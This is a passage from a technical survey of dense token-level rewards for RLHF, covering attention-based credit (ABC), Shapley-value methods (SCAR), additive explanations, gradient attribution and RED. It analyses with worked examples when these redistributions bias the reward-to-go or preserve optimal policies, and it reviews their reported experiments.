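PPO and related policy-gradient algorithms estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the expected return. The basic version samples a response and, for each token yⱼ, multiplies the vector ∇log π(yⱼ|sⱼ₋₁), the direction that makes the token more probable, by the return. To make the estimate less noisy, the algorithm usually replaces the return with the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward.

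The usual justification is that an action cannot affect what came before it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it pointless to credit an action with past rewards. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, sets out the exact condition. Suppose that the reward rₜ of an earlier token does not depend on yⱼ. Given the prefix sⱼ₋₁ and the rewards up to that point, rₜ is then a constant, and its average contribution to the gradient is

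E[ rₜ ∇log π(yⱼ|sⱼ₋₁) ] = rₜ ∇( sum of π(y|sⱼ₋₁) over all tokens y ) = rₜ ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of the next token always sum to 1, so a constant reward does not push them in any direction. Other works make the same assumption explicitly. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (2020) assumes that rewards depend on the past but not on the future. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers methods that train a language model on text it generates, with token rewards computed from a second model's probabilities. It justifies dropping past rewards on the grounds that the prefix determines them.

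ABC violates this assumption, because the reward for an earlier token depends on what the model writes next. Chan and colleagues do not discuss the effect on the gradient, but it follows from applying Siboni's condition to their reward. Take β = 1 and suppose that after b the model writes a or b with probability ½ each. Let one parameter control the choice, so that raising it by a small amount changes log π by half that amount, upwards for a and downwards for b. The average gradient for the second token is then

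- ¼ · 3 − ¼ · 2 = 0.25 with the whole return
- ¼ · 0.3 − ¼ · 1.6 = −0.325 with the reward-to-go
- ¼ · 2.7 − ¼ · 0.4 = 0.575 from the dropped reward of the first token.

The last two add up to the first. Training with the whole return raises the probability of a after b, as it should, but training with the reward-to-go raises the probability of b, because the last token's reward is 1.6 in bb and 0.3 in ba. The signs are the same for any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Training with the reward-to-go therefore moves the model away from ba, which has a score of 3, and towards bb, which has a score of 2. No response starting with a has a score above 2 either, so the model loses the best response altogether.

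A critic, a learned estimate of the expected reward-to-go from a prefix, does not solve the problem. At equal probabilities, its correct value after b is 0.95. Subtracting this leaves −0.65 for a and +0.65 for b, so the difference between the two tokens does not change.

The problem also arises at values of β below 1. In the mixed form, the second token receives 3 − 2.7β for a and 2 − 0.4β for b, so the reward-to-go is higher for the wrong token once β exceeds 10/23, or about 0.43. The additive form, for which Chan and colleagues stated their proposition, also fails here, because it gives 3.3 for a and 3.6 for b.

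This bias has the same cause as the error in the proof. The attention shares of all tokens before yⱼ sum to R(x,y) · (α₁ + … + αⱼ₋₁), which is the proposed potential at the prefix sⱼ₋₁. If that quantity were a function of the prefix, as the proof assumes, the dropped rewards would average to zero and the reward-to-go would be unbiased.

A wider definition of potentials does not help either. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) allows potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, but still imposes its condition on the final potential. ABC violates this condition because the difference between the final and the current potential depends on the next token. After b, the difference is 0.3 if the model writes a and 1.6 if it writes b. The paper's method for converting an arbitrary added reward into a safe one assumes that the reward is "future-agnostic",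 meaning it does not depend on later actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the same restriction. Forbes and colleagues also report that Behboudian and others found a similar failure in an earlier conversion method, which kept the first action of an episode optimal but not necessarily the later ones. The first token in ABC is also safe from this bias, since its reward-to-go is the whole return.

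The bias can also be described as a change in reward. On average, the reward-to-go gradient is the same as if each token earned its expected reward under the current policy, given the text up to and including that token. In the example, b as the first token would then earn (2.7 + 0.4)/2 = 1.55 in both responses, and the returns of ba and bb would be 1.85 and 3.15. This averaged reward involves no hindsight, so it has a potential on the prefix tree. But the leaf potentials are −1.15 and +1.15, so the returns no longer match the scores. Arjona-Medina and colleagues objected to hindsight mainly because it makes rewards noisy, but combining it with the reward-to-go can also change what the model learns.

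Multiplying every token's vector by the whole return would remove the bias, but it would also remove the effect of ABC. This is because the whole return is R(x,y), which is already every token's reward-to-go under the sparse reward. A return-equivalent redistribution can change the gradient estimate only if the algorithm treats earlier and later rewards differently, and for hindsight rewards this difference in treatment causes the bias.

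The bias also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which preference comparisons do not determine. If we subtract 2 from every score in the example and keep the attention weights fixed, the last token earns 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 in ba and 0.8 · 0 = 0 in bb, so the reward-to-go favours the correct token. Adding 10 to the original scores gives 1.3 and 9.6, which makes the error larger. Under the sparse reward, such a shift adds the same amount to every reward-to-go and does not affect the choice. Chan and colleagues trained without normalising the scores, so they kept the reward model's original zero point.

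The strength of the bias depends on how much the weights vary between continuations. If all the attention fell on the last token, ABC would be identical to the sparse reward and have no bias. Weights concentrated near the end of a response would limit the bias for most tokens, but also how much ABC can add to the sparse reward.

### Equal shares

The simplest redistribution gives each of the n tokens R(x,y)/n. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) describes this as non-committal credit, a natural choice when nothing is known about which steps mattered. Chan and colleagues use a version of it as a baseline.

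Giving each of a response's n tokens an equal share of the score is return-equivalent, but these shares are hindsight rewards too, since neither the score nor the length is known until the response ends. After k tokens, the reward-to-go is R(x,y) · (n − k)/n. If all continuations of a prefix have the same length, the factor (n − k)/n is the same for all of them, so the reward-to-go ranks them in the same order as the score. But at the last token of a 100-token response, the reward-to-go then reflects only a hundredth of any difference in score.

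If response lengths vary, equal shares can favour the wrong continuation. Suppose 10 tokens are already written. A response that ends at 20 tokens with a score of 3 has a reward-to-go of 3 · 10/20 = 1.5. One that ends at 40 tokens with a score of 2.5 has 2.5 · 30/40 = 1.875, so the longer response looks better despite its lower score. With negative scores, shorter responses gain an advantage instead. As with ABC, the direction of the error depends on the zero point of the reward scale.

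The original method of Gangwani and colleagues goes beyond an equal split by rewarding each step with the average return of all past episodes that contain it, after scaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1. They derive it from a smoothed version of the original objective and do not claim that the method preserves each episode's return.

In the four-response tree, suppose that the past episodes contain each response equally often, and give each of the two tokens half of its average score, without the scaling. A first token a then gets half of 1.5, and a first token b half of 2.5. The returns of aa, ab, ba and bb are 1.75, 1.25, 2.75 and 2.25. The reward for a step no longer depends on the tokens that follow in the same response, so this source of bias disappears. But aa and bb now have different returns although both score 2, so return equivalence is lost. In long texts the same prefix rarely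 occurs twice, and averaging over a single response gives the same result as the hindsight split. For large continuous problems, Gangwani and colleagues use the return of a single episode and rely on the network to generalise between similar steps.

### What the experiments found

In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks, using PPO for training and the same total reward for every method. GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J learned to summarise Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model learned to give helpful answers, scored by a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

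| Task | ABC | Sparse reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

The advantage of attention is clearest for the film reviews, where equal shares did worse than the sparse reward. ABC reached the sparse method's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. For summaries, the intervals overlap, so the experiment shows no clear difference. In dialogue, ABC gained 0.77 points over the sparse reward and equal shares gained 0.66, so most of the improvement came from spreading the score rather than from the attention weights.

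An average over training reflects how fast a model learns as well as how good its final policy is. For dialogue, Chan and colleagues therefore also compared responses with AlpacaEval 2.0, which automatically approximates human preferences. The ABC model's answer won against the sparse-reward model's in 69.32 ± 1.62% of cases. They did not report such a comparison with equal shares, so the figure does not isolate the effect of attention.

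They attribute part of the gain to the critic, whose prediction error was much lower with ABC, presumably because the reward arrives in many small amounts instead of all at once. Their results on response length are consistent with this. As they forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, in steps from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160, more and more runs with the sparse reward failed, while all the methods that spread the score remained stable, including the one that splits it equally. They did not search extensively for better training settings, which might have prevented some of the failures.

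Chan and colleagues ran two further tests on the film reviews. In the first, they took the attention weights from the language model being trained instead of the reward model. This did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as the sparse reward, which suggests that the reward model's weights carry useful information about the score. In the second, they varied β, with ten runs per value. The average reward rose steadily with β and appeared to peak at β = 1, the value that their proposition excludes and at which the hindsight bias has its full effect. The benefits of a denser reward therefore outweighed any bias on this task, but the result does not show that the bias was absent, because nobody knows the best achievable policy.

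Chan and colleagues call the dialogue experiment a proof of concept, and all three language models are small by 2026 standards. ABC's advantage over the sparse reward has also not proved robust, since ABC did worse than ordinary PPO in a later comparison by the developers of a competing method.

### Weighting the update instead of the reward

Several methods from 2026 still compute token weights from the finished response but no longer turn them into separate rewards. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) averages attention maps from the middle third of the language model's layers to find the tokens through which information reaches the final answer, then scales up the training loss on those tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among tokens, with non-negative shares. It uses each share to scale the advantage of the whole response, which is how much better or worse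 the response did than a baseline.

These methods do not add up later rewards, so they have no earlier rewards to drop, but their weights still depend on later tokens. A baseline normally has no effect on the average gradient, for the same reason that a constant earlier reward has none. This no longer holds when the baseline is multiplied by a hindsight weight. In the example, the second token's weight is 0.1 for a and 0.8 for b. With a baseline of 2.5, the weighted advantage is 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 for a and 0.8 · (−0.5) = −0.4 for b, so training correctly moves towards a. With a baseline of 1, the values are 0.2 and 0.8, and training moves towards b. A baseline close to the expected score from the current prefix therefore gives some protection that ABC's token rewards lack, because the sign of the update then depends on the response as a whole.

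*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) computes weights between 0 and 1 from how the later text affects the model's predictions for earlier tokens. It takes its baseline from the average reward of earlier training batches and proves that the gradient is unbiased with this baseline, but the proof only covers the gradient before the weights are applied. When the weights depend on later tokens, even the direction of the update can depend on the baseline, as the example above shows.

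## Sharing the score by attribution methods: Shapley values, additive explanations and gradients

Attention weights cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the score. Attribution methods are designed to show this by estimating how the score would change if part of the response were missing. A token that lowers the score can then receive a negative share. However, the effects of removing tokens one at a time do not generally add up to the score, because each token's effect depends on the others.

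### Shapley values: SCAR

The Shapley value is a standard solution in cooperative game theory for dividing what players earn together. Cao, Zhang and colleagues apply it to text in *SCAR*. The players are consecutive units of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. A coalition S is any subset of these units, and its value v(S) is the reward model's score for the response when blank spaces replace all the other units. The coalition of all N units has the value R(x,y), and *SCAR* sets the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero.

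Imagine that the units join a blank response one at a time. Each new unit changes the value by an amount that depends on the units already present. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of joining:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain unit i. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

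With two tokens there are only two orders. Suppose the reward model gives these scores to the responses ba and bb from the four-response tree and to their blanked versions:

| Text | blank, blank | b, blank | blank, a | blank, b | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For the response ba, the two orders give:

- b joins first and adds 1 − 0 = 1, then a adds 3 − 1 = 2
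- a joins first and adds 0 − 0 = 0, then b adds 3 − 0 = 3.

The Shapley value of b is therefore (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and that of a is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. They sum to 3, the score of ba. The same calculation for bb gives 0.5 for the first b and 1.5 for the second, which sum to 2.

The Shapley values add up to the right total whatever scores the blanked texts receive. In each order, the intermediate values cancel, so the changes add up to v(all units) − v(∅). The average over orders has the same total, which is R(x,y) when v(∅) is zero. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and for token rewards it is return equivalence. A reward model may score blanked texts badly because its training data contain none, but these errors affect only how the score is divided among the units.

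SCAR assigns each unit's Shapley value to the unit's last token. Like the mixed form of ABC, it can combine these values with the sparse reward, using weights α and 1 − α, which keeps the return at R(x,y).

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

According to Theorem 3.1 in the SCAR paper, the new reward and the original one have the same optimal policies. In Appendix A, Cao and colleagues start from the theorem of Ng and colleagues and say they need to show that the two rewards differ by a potential difference at each step. They write the difference between the rewards as α times the Shapley reward, minus αR(x,y) on the last token, but they never specify a potential. They then add these differences over the whole response, use efficiency to show the sum is zero, and conclude that every policy has the same expected return under both rewards.

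This proof of return equivalence is valid, and the theorem follows from it. However, it does not support the paper's closing claim that SCAR preserves the optimal policy through potential-based shaping. In the example, the first b's reward is 2 if the next token is a and 0.5 if it is b. This reward depends on a later token because half of the orders add the second token before the first, so it cannot come from a potential on prefixes. SCAR's rewards are thus hindsight rewards, subject to the same reward-to-go bias as ABC's. In the example, the last token's reward is 1 in ba but 1.5 in bb.

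*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) restates the theorem and, like the SCAR paper, calls the process with Shapley rewards a Markov decision process. Because these rewards depend on later tokens, the process is one only in the wider sense that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced, which is enough for return equivalence.

### The score of a blank response

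A reward model may give a blank response a nonzero score. Suppose it gives a response of two blanks a score of −1, and a developer uses this measured value for v(∅). The shares become 2.5 and 1.5 in ba, and 1 and 2 in bb. They now sum to R(x,y) − v(∅), so the returns are 4 and 3, each one point above the score. Setting v(∅) to zero hides this offset by spreading the blank response's score equally over the units. Here that adds −0.5 to each share and restores the original values.

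The offset is harmless only if it is the same for every response to a prompt. Blanks replace the missing units, so a longer response leaves a longer blank text, which may score differently. Suppose a 10-token response scores 3 and its blank version −1, while a 40-token response scores 2.5 and its blank version −2. If v(∅) is the measured score of the blank version, the returns are 4 and 4.5, so the response with the lower score gets the higher return. The convention v(∅) = 0 prevents this.

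Ideally, Cao and colleagues would fill the gaps with text sampled from the policy instead of blanks. If the sampled text could have any length, the empty coalition's value would be the prompt's expected score, which is the same for all responses to that prompt.

### Owen values

An exact calculation is impossible for long responses because it needs the scores of all 2ᴺ coalitions. SCAR reduces N by using phrases from a grammatical parse as the units for medium-length responses and sentences for long ones. It also replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which arrange the units in nested groups. To calculate a unit's value, the method considers different subsets of the unit's own group but includes or excludes every other group as a whole. The number of scores needed then grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ.

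Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, use the same shortcut and describe it as provably giving the same result as Shapley values. Their own example shows that it need not. They assign scores to the sentence "I like apples" and its masked versions:

| Tokens kept | none | I | like | apples | I, like | I, apples | like, apples | all |
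|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Shapley values of the three tokens are about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. If "I" and "like" form a group, only the four orders that keep them together count, and the Owen values are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Before rounding, both sets add up to the full score of 2.1, because the changes in each order add up to that score. This shortcut therefore changes the shares but preserves return equivalence.

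### SCAR's results

Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to write positive film reviews, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, and the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA to follow instructions. They compared SCAR with the sparse reward, equal shares and ABC, using PPO and five random seeds. The table gives average rewards on test data for three of the methods.

| Task | Sparse reward | Equal shares | SCAR |
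|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Instructions | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR has the highest reward on every task, although a spread of 0.00 across five separate training runs is surprisingly small. On the instruction task, equal shares did worse than the sparse reward. Chan and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of model, but they averaged the reward over training instead of measuring it at the end.

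Cao and colleagues also used language models as judges. For summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's output to the sparse reward's in 61.2% of comparisons and to ABC's in 60.3%. For instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's output to the sparse reward's in 56.3% of comparisons and to ABC's in 54.9%. These margins are smaller than the reward for summaries would suggest.

The size of the units mainly affects how much compute training takes. In the summary task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The two reward curves were similar, but the comparison shows only one run of each version because token-level training took too much compute to repeat. According to the paper, the method also does not suit rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematics, because they cannot score a partial text meaningfully. *SSVPO*, a later method for mathematical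 reasoning, uses the steps of a solution as units and measures their contributions by reordering them.

### Additive explanations and learned weights

Koo and colleagues treat the division of the score as a problem of explaining the reward model. They use two established tools, SHAP and LIME, which approximate a complicated model near one input with a simple sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ.

Here zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked. The tools fit the coefficients to the scores of many masked versions of the response. SHAP fits them so that φ₁, …, φₙ are Shapley values.

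The base value φ₀ is the predicted score of a fully masked response. With all tokens present, SHAP gives φ₁ + … + φₙ = R(x,y) − φ₀, so the attributions sum to the score minus a constant offset if φ₀ is the same for every response to the prompt. LIME only approximates the score and fits a new φ₀ for each response, so the sum of its coefficients can differ from the score by a different amount for each response.

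Koo and colleagues claim that any additive explanation gives potential-based shaping. Their proof leaves out φ₀, treats the sum of the coefficients as approximately equal to the reward, and proposes the potential

Φ(sₜ) = w(φ₁ + … + φₜ),

where w is a weight. The proof has the same two gaps as the one for ABC: the coefficients come from the finished response, and the leaf values, w(R(x,y) − φ₀), differ between responses. If a developer added the SHAP coefficients, weighted by w, to the sparse reward, the return would be (1 + w)R(x,y) − wφ₀. With a positive w and a constant φ₀, this preserves the ranking of responses, but the reason is the total and not the proposed potential.

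In training, Koo and colleagues first apply the softmax function to the coefficients, replacing each φₜ with exp(φₜ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive and sum to 1. Each token receives its softmax share of the score, multiplied by a weight w₁, and the last token also receives the sparse reward, multiplied by w₂. The weights sum to 1, so the return is w₁R(x,y) + w₂R(x,y) = R(x,y). Adding a second or third explanation with its own weight does not change this. The learned weights therefore affect only how the score is divided among the tokens, and the base value φ₀ does not affect the total. Without the softmax, the return would be R(x,y) − w₁φ₀, and any variation in φ₀ between responses would distort their ranking more as w₁ increased.

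The softmax also discards the sign of each contribution, which was the main advantage over attention. For example, if two tokens have coefficients 1 and −3 and the response scores −2, their softmax shares are about 0.98 and 0.02. The rewards still sum to −2, but the helpful token receives −1.96 and the harmful one only −0.04.

To choose the weights, Koo and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a search method for settings that are expensive to test. In each of 25 trials, the search proposes weights, PPO trains briefly with them, and the average reward on validation prompts guides the next proposal. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, they report these average test rewards:

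| Token reward | Average test reward |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 5.94 |
| Attention (ABC) | 6.24 |
| SHAP, weights set by hand | 5.91 |
| LIME, weights set by hand | 5.86 |
| SHAP and LIME, learned weights | 6.58 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, learned weights | 5.74 |

With weights set by hand, neither explanation beats the sparse reward on this measure, although both did better when GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. In the last row, a weight of zero on attention would have reproduced the better combination above it, so 25 trials were not enough to find good weights for all three explanations.

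### Gradients and the error in the sum

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, look for a cheaper measure. A network represents each token i by a vector eᵢ, called its embedding. They define the token's influence Iᵢ as the drop in the score when the embedding of a padding token, e₀, replaces eᵢ. Measuring this directly would require a separate run of the reward model for every token, so they estimate it from the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding:

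Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀).

One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all tokens.

Even exact influences would not generally sum to the score. With the blanked scores used for SCAR, removing b from ba lowers the score by 3 − 0 = 3 and removing a lowers it by 3 − 1 = 2. These influences total 5, more than the response's score of 3, because both include the tokens' joint effect. In bb the influences are 0 and 1, a total of 1 for a score of 2, because the first b adds nothing once the second is present.

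The gradient estimates also contain error because neural networks are not linear. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of zero embeddings and shows that the estimates sum approximately to the difference between the model's output for the response and its output for the baseline. The sum would be exact if the output were a linear function of the embeddings.

The error can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose each token has a strength, and a response's score is the sum of its token strengths, up to a maximum of 3. The tokens of ba have strengths 2 and 2, so ba scores 3. Those of bb have strengths 2 and 0, so bb scores 2. If the baseline strength is zero, each gradient estimate is the token's strength times the slope of the score. For bb the slope is 1, and the estimates 2 and 0 sum to the score. For ba, which is above the ceiling, the slope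 is zero, so both estimates are zero. A model trained on the raw estimates would prefer bb, with a return of 2, to ba, with a return of 0. Zhang and colleagues take the gradient of the log-probability of a model's verdict, which flattens in a similar way when that probability is close to 1.

Let ε(y) be the return of response y minus its score. The best response y* keeps the highest return exactly when every response y with a lower score satisfies

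ε(y) − ε(y*) < R(x,y*) − R(x,y).

In the example, ε is 0 for bb and −3 for ba, a difference of 3, while the scores differ by only 1. A constant error, or offset, cancels on the left. If all errors lie within δ of a common offset, the response with the highest return scores at most 2δ less than the highest-scoring response. A first-order approximation alone does not provide such a δ.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the response. For ba, the total strength rises from 0 to 4, and the slope is 1 for the first three quarters of the path. Each token therefore gets 0.75 · 2 = 1.5, and the sum is 3. This takes several passes through the network instead of one. RUDDER's correction on the last token would also fix the total.

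### Turning gradients into shares

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the gradients only to divide the score. They ask a language-model judge whether a response meets a given criterion, such as giving accurate medical advice. For each token, they multiply the gradient of the verdict's log-probability by the token's embedding. A softmax turns the results into shares that sum to 1, and each token receives its share of the criterion's reward. The token rewards therefore add up to the criterion's reward even when the gradients are poor, so return equivalence comes from the softmax, not the paper's first-order argument. With several criteria, they divide by the sum of the positive criterion weights, which is the same for all responses to a prompt.

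A criterion can also have a negative weight, for instance if it describes a mistake. The judge's "true" then means that the mistake is present, and the tokens that contributed most to this verdict receive the largest penalties. The softmax therefore penalizes the right tokens, which it does not do when a reward model gives a negative score.

Zhang and colleagues train with an adapted version of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 68.9 points with their method, 65.9 with ordinary GRPO and 67.0 with RuscaRL, another method that uses one reward per response.

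Wu and colleagues also apply a softmax, but keep the full score on every token. In the version accepted at the CVPR conference, token i receives

R + ωR · exp(Iᵢ) / (exp(I₁) + … + exp(I_N)),

where ω controls the strength of the token-level part. They state that these rewards sum exactly to the original reward. As printed, the N copies of R and the shares of ωR sum to (N + ω)R. This is a response-dependent error, because N varies. With ω = 0.5, a 100-token response that scores 0.9 has a return of 90.45, and a 200-token response that scores 0.5 has a return of 100.25.

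Wu and colleagues drop this claim in a revised version from October 2026. They divide the score of each reasoning step among its tokens in proportion to the absolute value of each token's influence, and still add the full step score to every token. The main results that appear in both versions are identical to the decimal, so it is very unlikely that both formulas describe the experiments.

Wu and colleagues add each token reward, with a weight, to the advantage that GRPO calculates from the correctness of the final answer. They do not sum the token rewards, so the wrong total does not enter training directly. The step scores come from a second model that judges the reasoning, so they change the objective as well as the division of credit, and neither guarantee covers this combination.

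The support for this token-level division is empirical. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% when only the final answer was rewarded, 50.6% with undivided step scores added, and 53.8% with the step scores divided among tokens. A version that penalised tokens with negative influence and rewarded those with positive influence reached 52.6%. The choice of baseline also affected accuracy: replacing the padding token with a zero embedding reduced it to 51.4%, and using the marker that ends the model's turn reduced it to 50.3%, slightly below the result with undivided step scores.

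## Replacing the final reward with differences of prefix scores: RED

Attention shares and Shapley values depend on the finished response, which biases the reward-to-go. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the reward model's scores for unfinished text. *R3HF* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, proposed the method under a different name.

### Reading the score at every token

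A typical reward model is a language model with a small output head, which turns the vector at the last token into a score. In such a network, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The head can therefore read the vector at any position, and the result is the score the model would give if the text stopped there. A single pass produces all the prefix scores u(s₀), u(s₁), …, u(sₙ), and the last of these is the sequence score R(x,y). RED gives each token the change in score that it causes:

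rₜ = u(sₜ) − u(sₜ₋₁).

The intermediate scores cancel over a whole response, so the return is

r₁ + … + rₙ = R(x,y) − u(s₀).

The return is the sequence score minus the score of the bare prompt. In the four-response tree, the prompt scores 1, the unfinished texts a and b score 4 and 1, and the rewards are:

| Response | First token | Second token | Return | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
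| ab | 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first token *a* gets a reward of 3 because of the misleading score of 4, but the second token's reward then subtracts all of the excess. The best response is still *ba*.

Like ABC and SCAR, RED has a mixed form, with weight β_c on the differences and 1 − β_c on the sparse reward. This β_c is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. The return of the mixed form is R(x,y) − β_c u(s₀). Li and colleagues set β_c to 1 in all their experiments except summarisation with LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5, where they used 0.5.

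Like RUDDER, RED rewards changes in a prediction, but it uses the existing reward model instead of training a predictor. RED needs no correction at the end because its last prediction is the final score itself. The only difference between the sum of the token rewards and that score comes from the prompt.

### The prompt's score is an offset

Li and colleagues concede that the prompt term breaks return equivalence and could in principle bias the choice of policy. To rule this out, they use a proof from the paper that introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In that paper, two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and the proof shows that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty.

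The appeal is correct, but the general argument about offsets is shorter and covers more cases. On any one prompt, RED lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, β_c u(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The offset differs between prompts, but the policy cannot gain by favouring prompts with a small offset, because the training data determine how often each prompt appears.

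The offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged even with the KL penalty. With the penalty, the optimal policy generates y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. The offset multiplies all these weights by the same factor, exp(−β_c u(s₀)/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

With β_c = 1, RED also does not depend on the reward model's zero point, because adding a constant such as 10 to every output of the head leaves each difference unchanged. But under ABC, such a shift can reverse the direction in which the reward-to-go pushes the model.

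Li and colleagues go further and regard the offset as an advantage, calling it dynamic reward initialisation. In their view, a positive prompt score encourages exploration and a negative one encourages caution. They tested this by distributing the offset equally across all tokens, so that the return matched the score exactly. On the question-answering dataset Nectar, the average test score was 2.772 with this correction and 3.475 without it. On the training prompts, the scores were almost equal, at 3.339 and 3.345.

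This test does not isolate the effect of the offset, because the correction turns RED into a hindsight method. It adds u(s₀)/n to each token's reward, and this amount depends on the final length n. If the prompt score is positive, the reward-to-go then favours longer responses, as it does with equal shares of a positive score, even though the returns are exact. Adding the whole offset to the first token would have corrected the total without this side effect.

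### The potential behind RED

The paper's second argument is that RED is potential-based shaping with the prefix scores as the potential. Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that shaping preserves the advantage of every action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same state. Their proof uses the relation V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), where V′ and V are the expected returns from a state with and without shaping. At a leaf, no reward remains, so V and V′ are both zero and Φ must be zero too. But the prefix score at a leaf is R(x,y), which is generally not zero.

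The proof also keeps the original reward and adds the shaping terms to it, whereas RED with β_c = 1 replaces that reward. If we take the replacement literally and set the original reward to zero, the proof would imply that RED is equivalent to a process in which every policy receives zero reward.

Both problems disappear with a small change to the potential. Let Φ equal the prefix score at every unfinished text, including the prompt, and zero at every leaf. RED is then exactly

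rₜ = sparse reward + β_c (Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)).

Before the last token, the sparse reward is zero and the formula gives β_c times the change in score. At the last token it gives R(x,y) − β_c u(sₙ₋₁). The mixed form gives the same amount, since

β_c (R(x,y) − u(sₙ₋₁)) + (1 − β_c) R(x,y) = R(x,y) − β_c u(sₙ₋₁).

The sequence score in RED's last difference is therefore the original reward, not a leaf potential. The potential is the same one that gave the returns 1, 0, 2 and 1 when we first added its differences to the sparse reward on the example tree. Adding all the differences of u while keeping the final reward would count R(x,y) twice.

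The identity assumes no discounting. Li and colleagues define γ as less than 1 in their general setup but use γ = 1 in their experiments, so the identity holds there.

### One transition is enough

Li and colleagues describe their rewards as non-Markov and use RUDDER's framework of sequence-Markov decision processes. This more general framework is harmless but unnecessary for RED, because the difference u(sₜ) − u(sₜ₋₁) depends only on the current prefix and the token that follows it. The reward is therefore Markov on the prefix tree.

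The practical benefit is an unbiased reward-to-go. From token t onward, the remaining rewards with β_c = 1 sum to

R(x,y) − u(sₜ₋₁).

The subtracted term is the same for every possible next token. After b, for example, the reward-to-go is 2 if the model writes a and 1 if it writes b, the same difference as between the scores 3 and 2. At equal probabilities, the average gradient for this choice is ¼ · 2 − ¼ · 1 = 0.25, as with the whole return. ABC gave −0.325 in the same situation. Since RED leaves the exact advantages unchanged, it can speed up learning only by affecting how training estimates them, for instance through the critic's errors.

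One derivation in the appendix leaves out the rewards of later tokens. Li and colleagues try to show that RED leads to DPO's training loss by writing the optimal probability of a token as proportional to π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) · exp(rₜ/β). That would be right if generation ended after the token. In the example tree, with β = 1 and a reference model that chooses each token with probability ½, a model following this formula would choose *a* as the first token about 95% of the time, because the reward is 3 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The true optimal policy under the KL penalty chooses *a* first only about 27% of the time, since the responses that start with *b* score higher. The formula also needs a separate normalising factor for every prefix, and these factors do not cancel between two responses that share only the prompt. The claim that RED and DPO have the same optimal policy still holds, because it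 follows from the equivalence of whole-response rewards rather than from this formula.

### When the offset depends on the policy

The prompt's score is a constant only if the policy wrote none of the prompt. In a conversation with several turns, the second turn's prompt includes the policy's first answer.

Suppose a developer scores each turn separately, applies RED to each, and trains the model on the sum. The prefix score starts at 0, and the model can first give answer A or answer B, both of which score 1. After the user's reply, the prefix score is 3 if the model gave A and 0 if it gave B. The second turn ends with a score of 3.5 after A and 2 after B.

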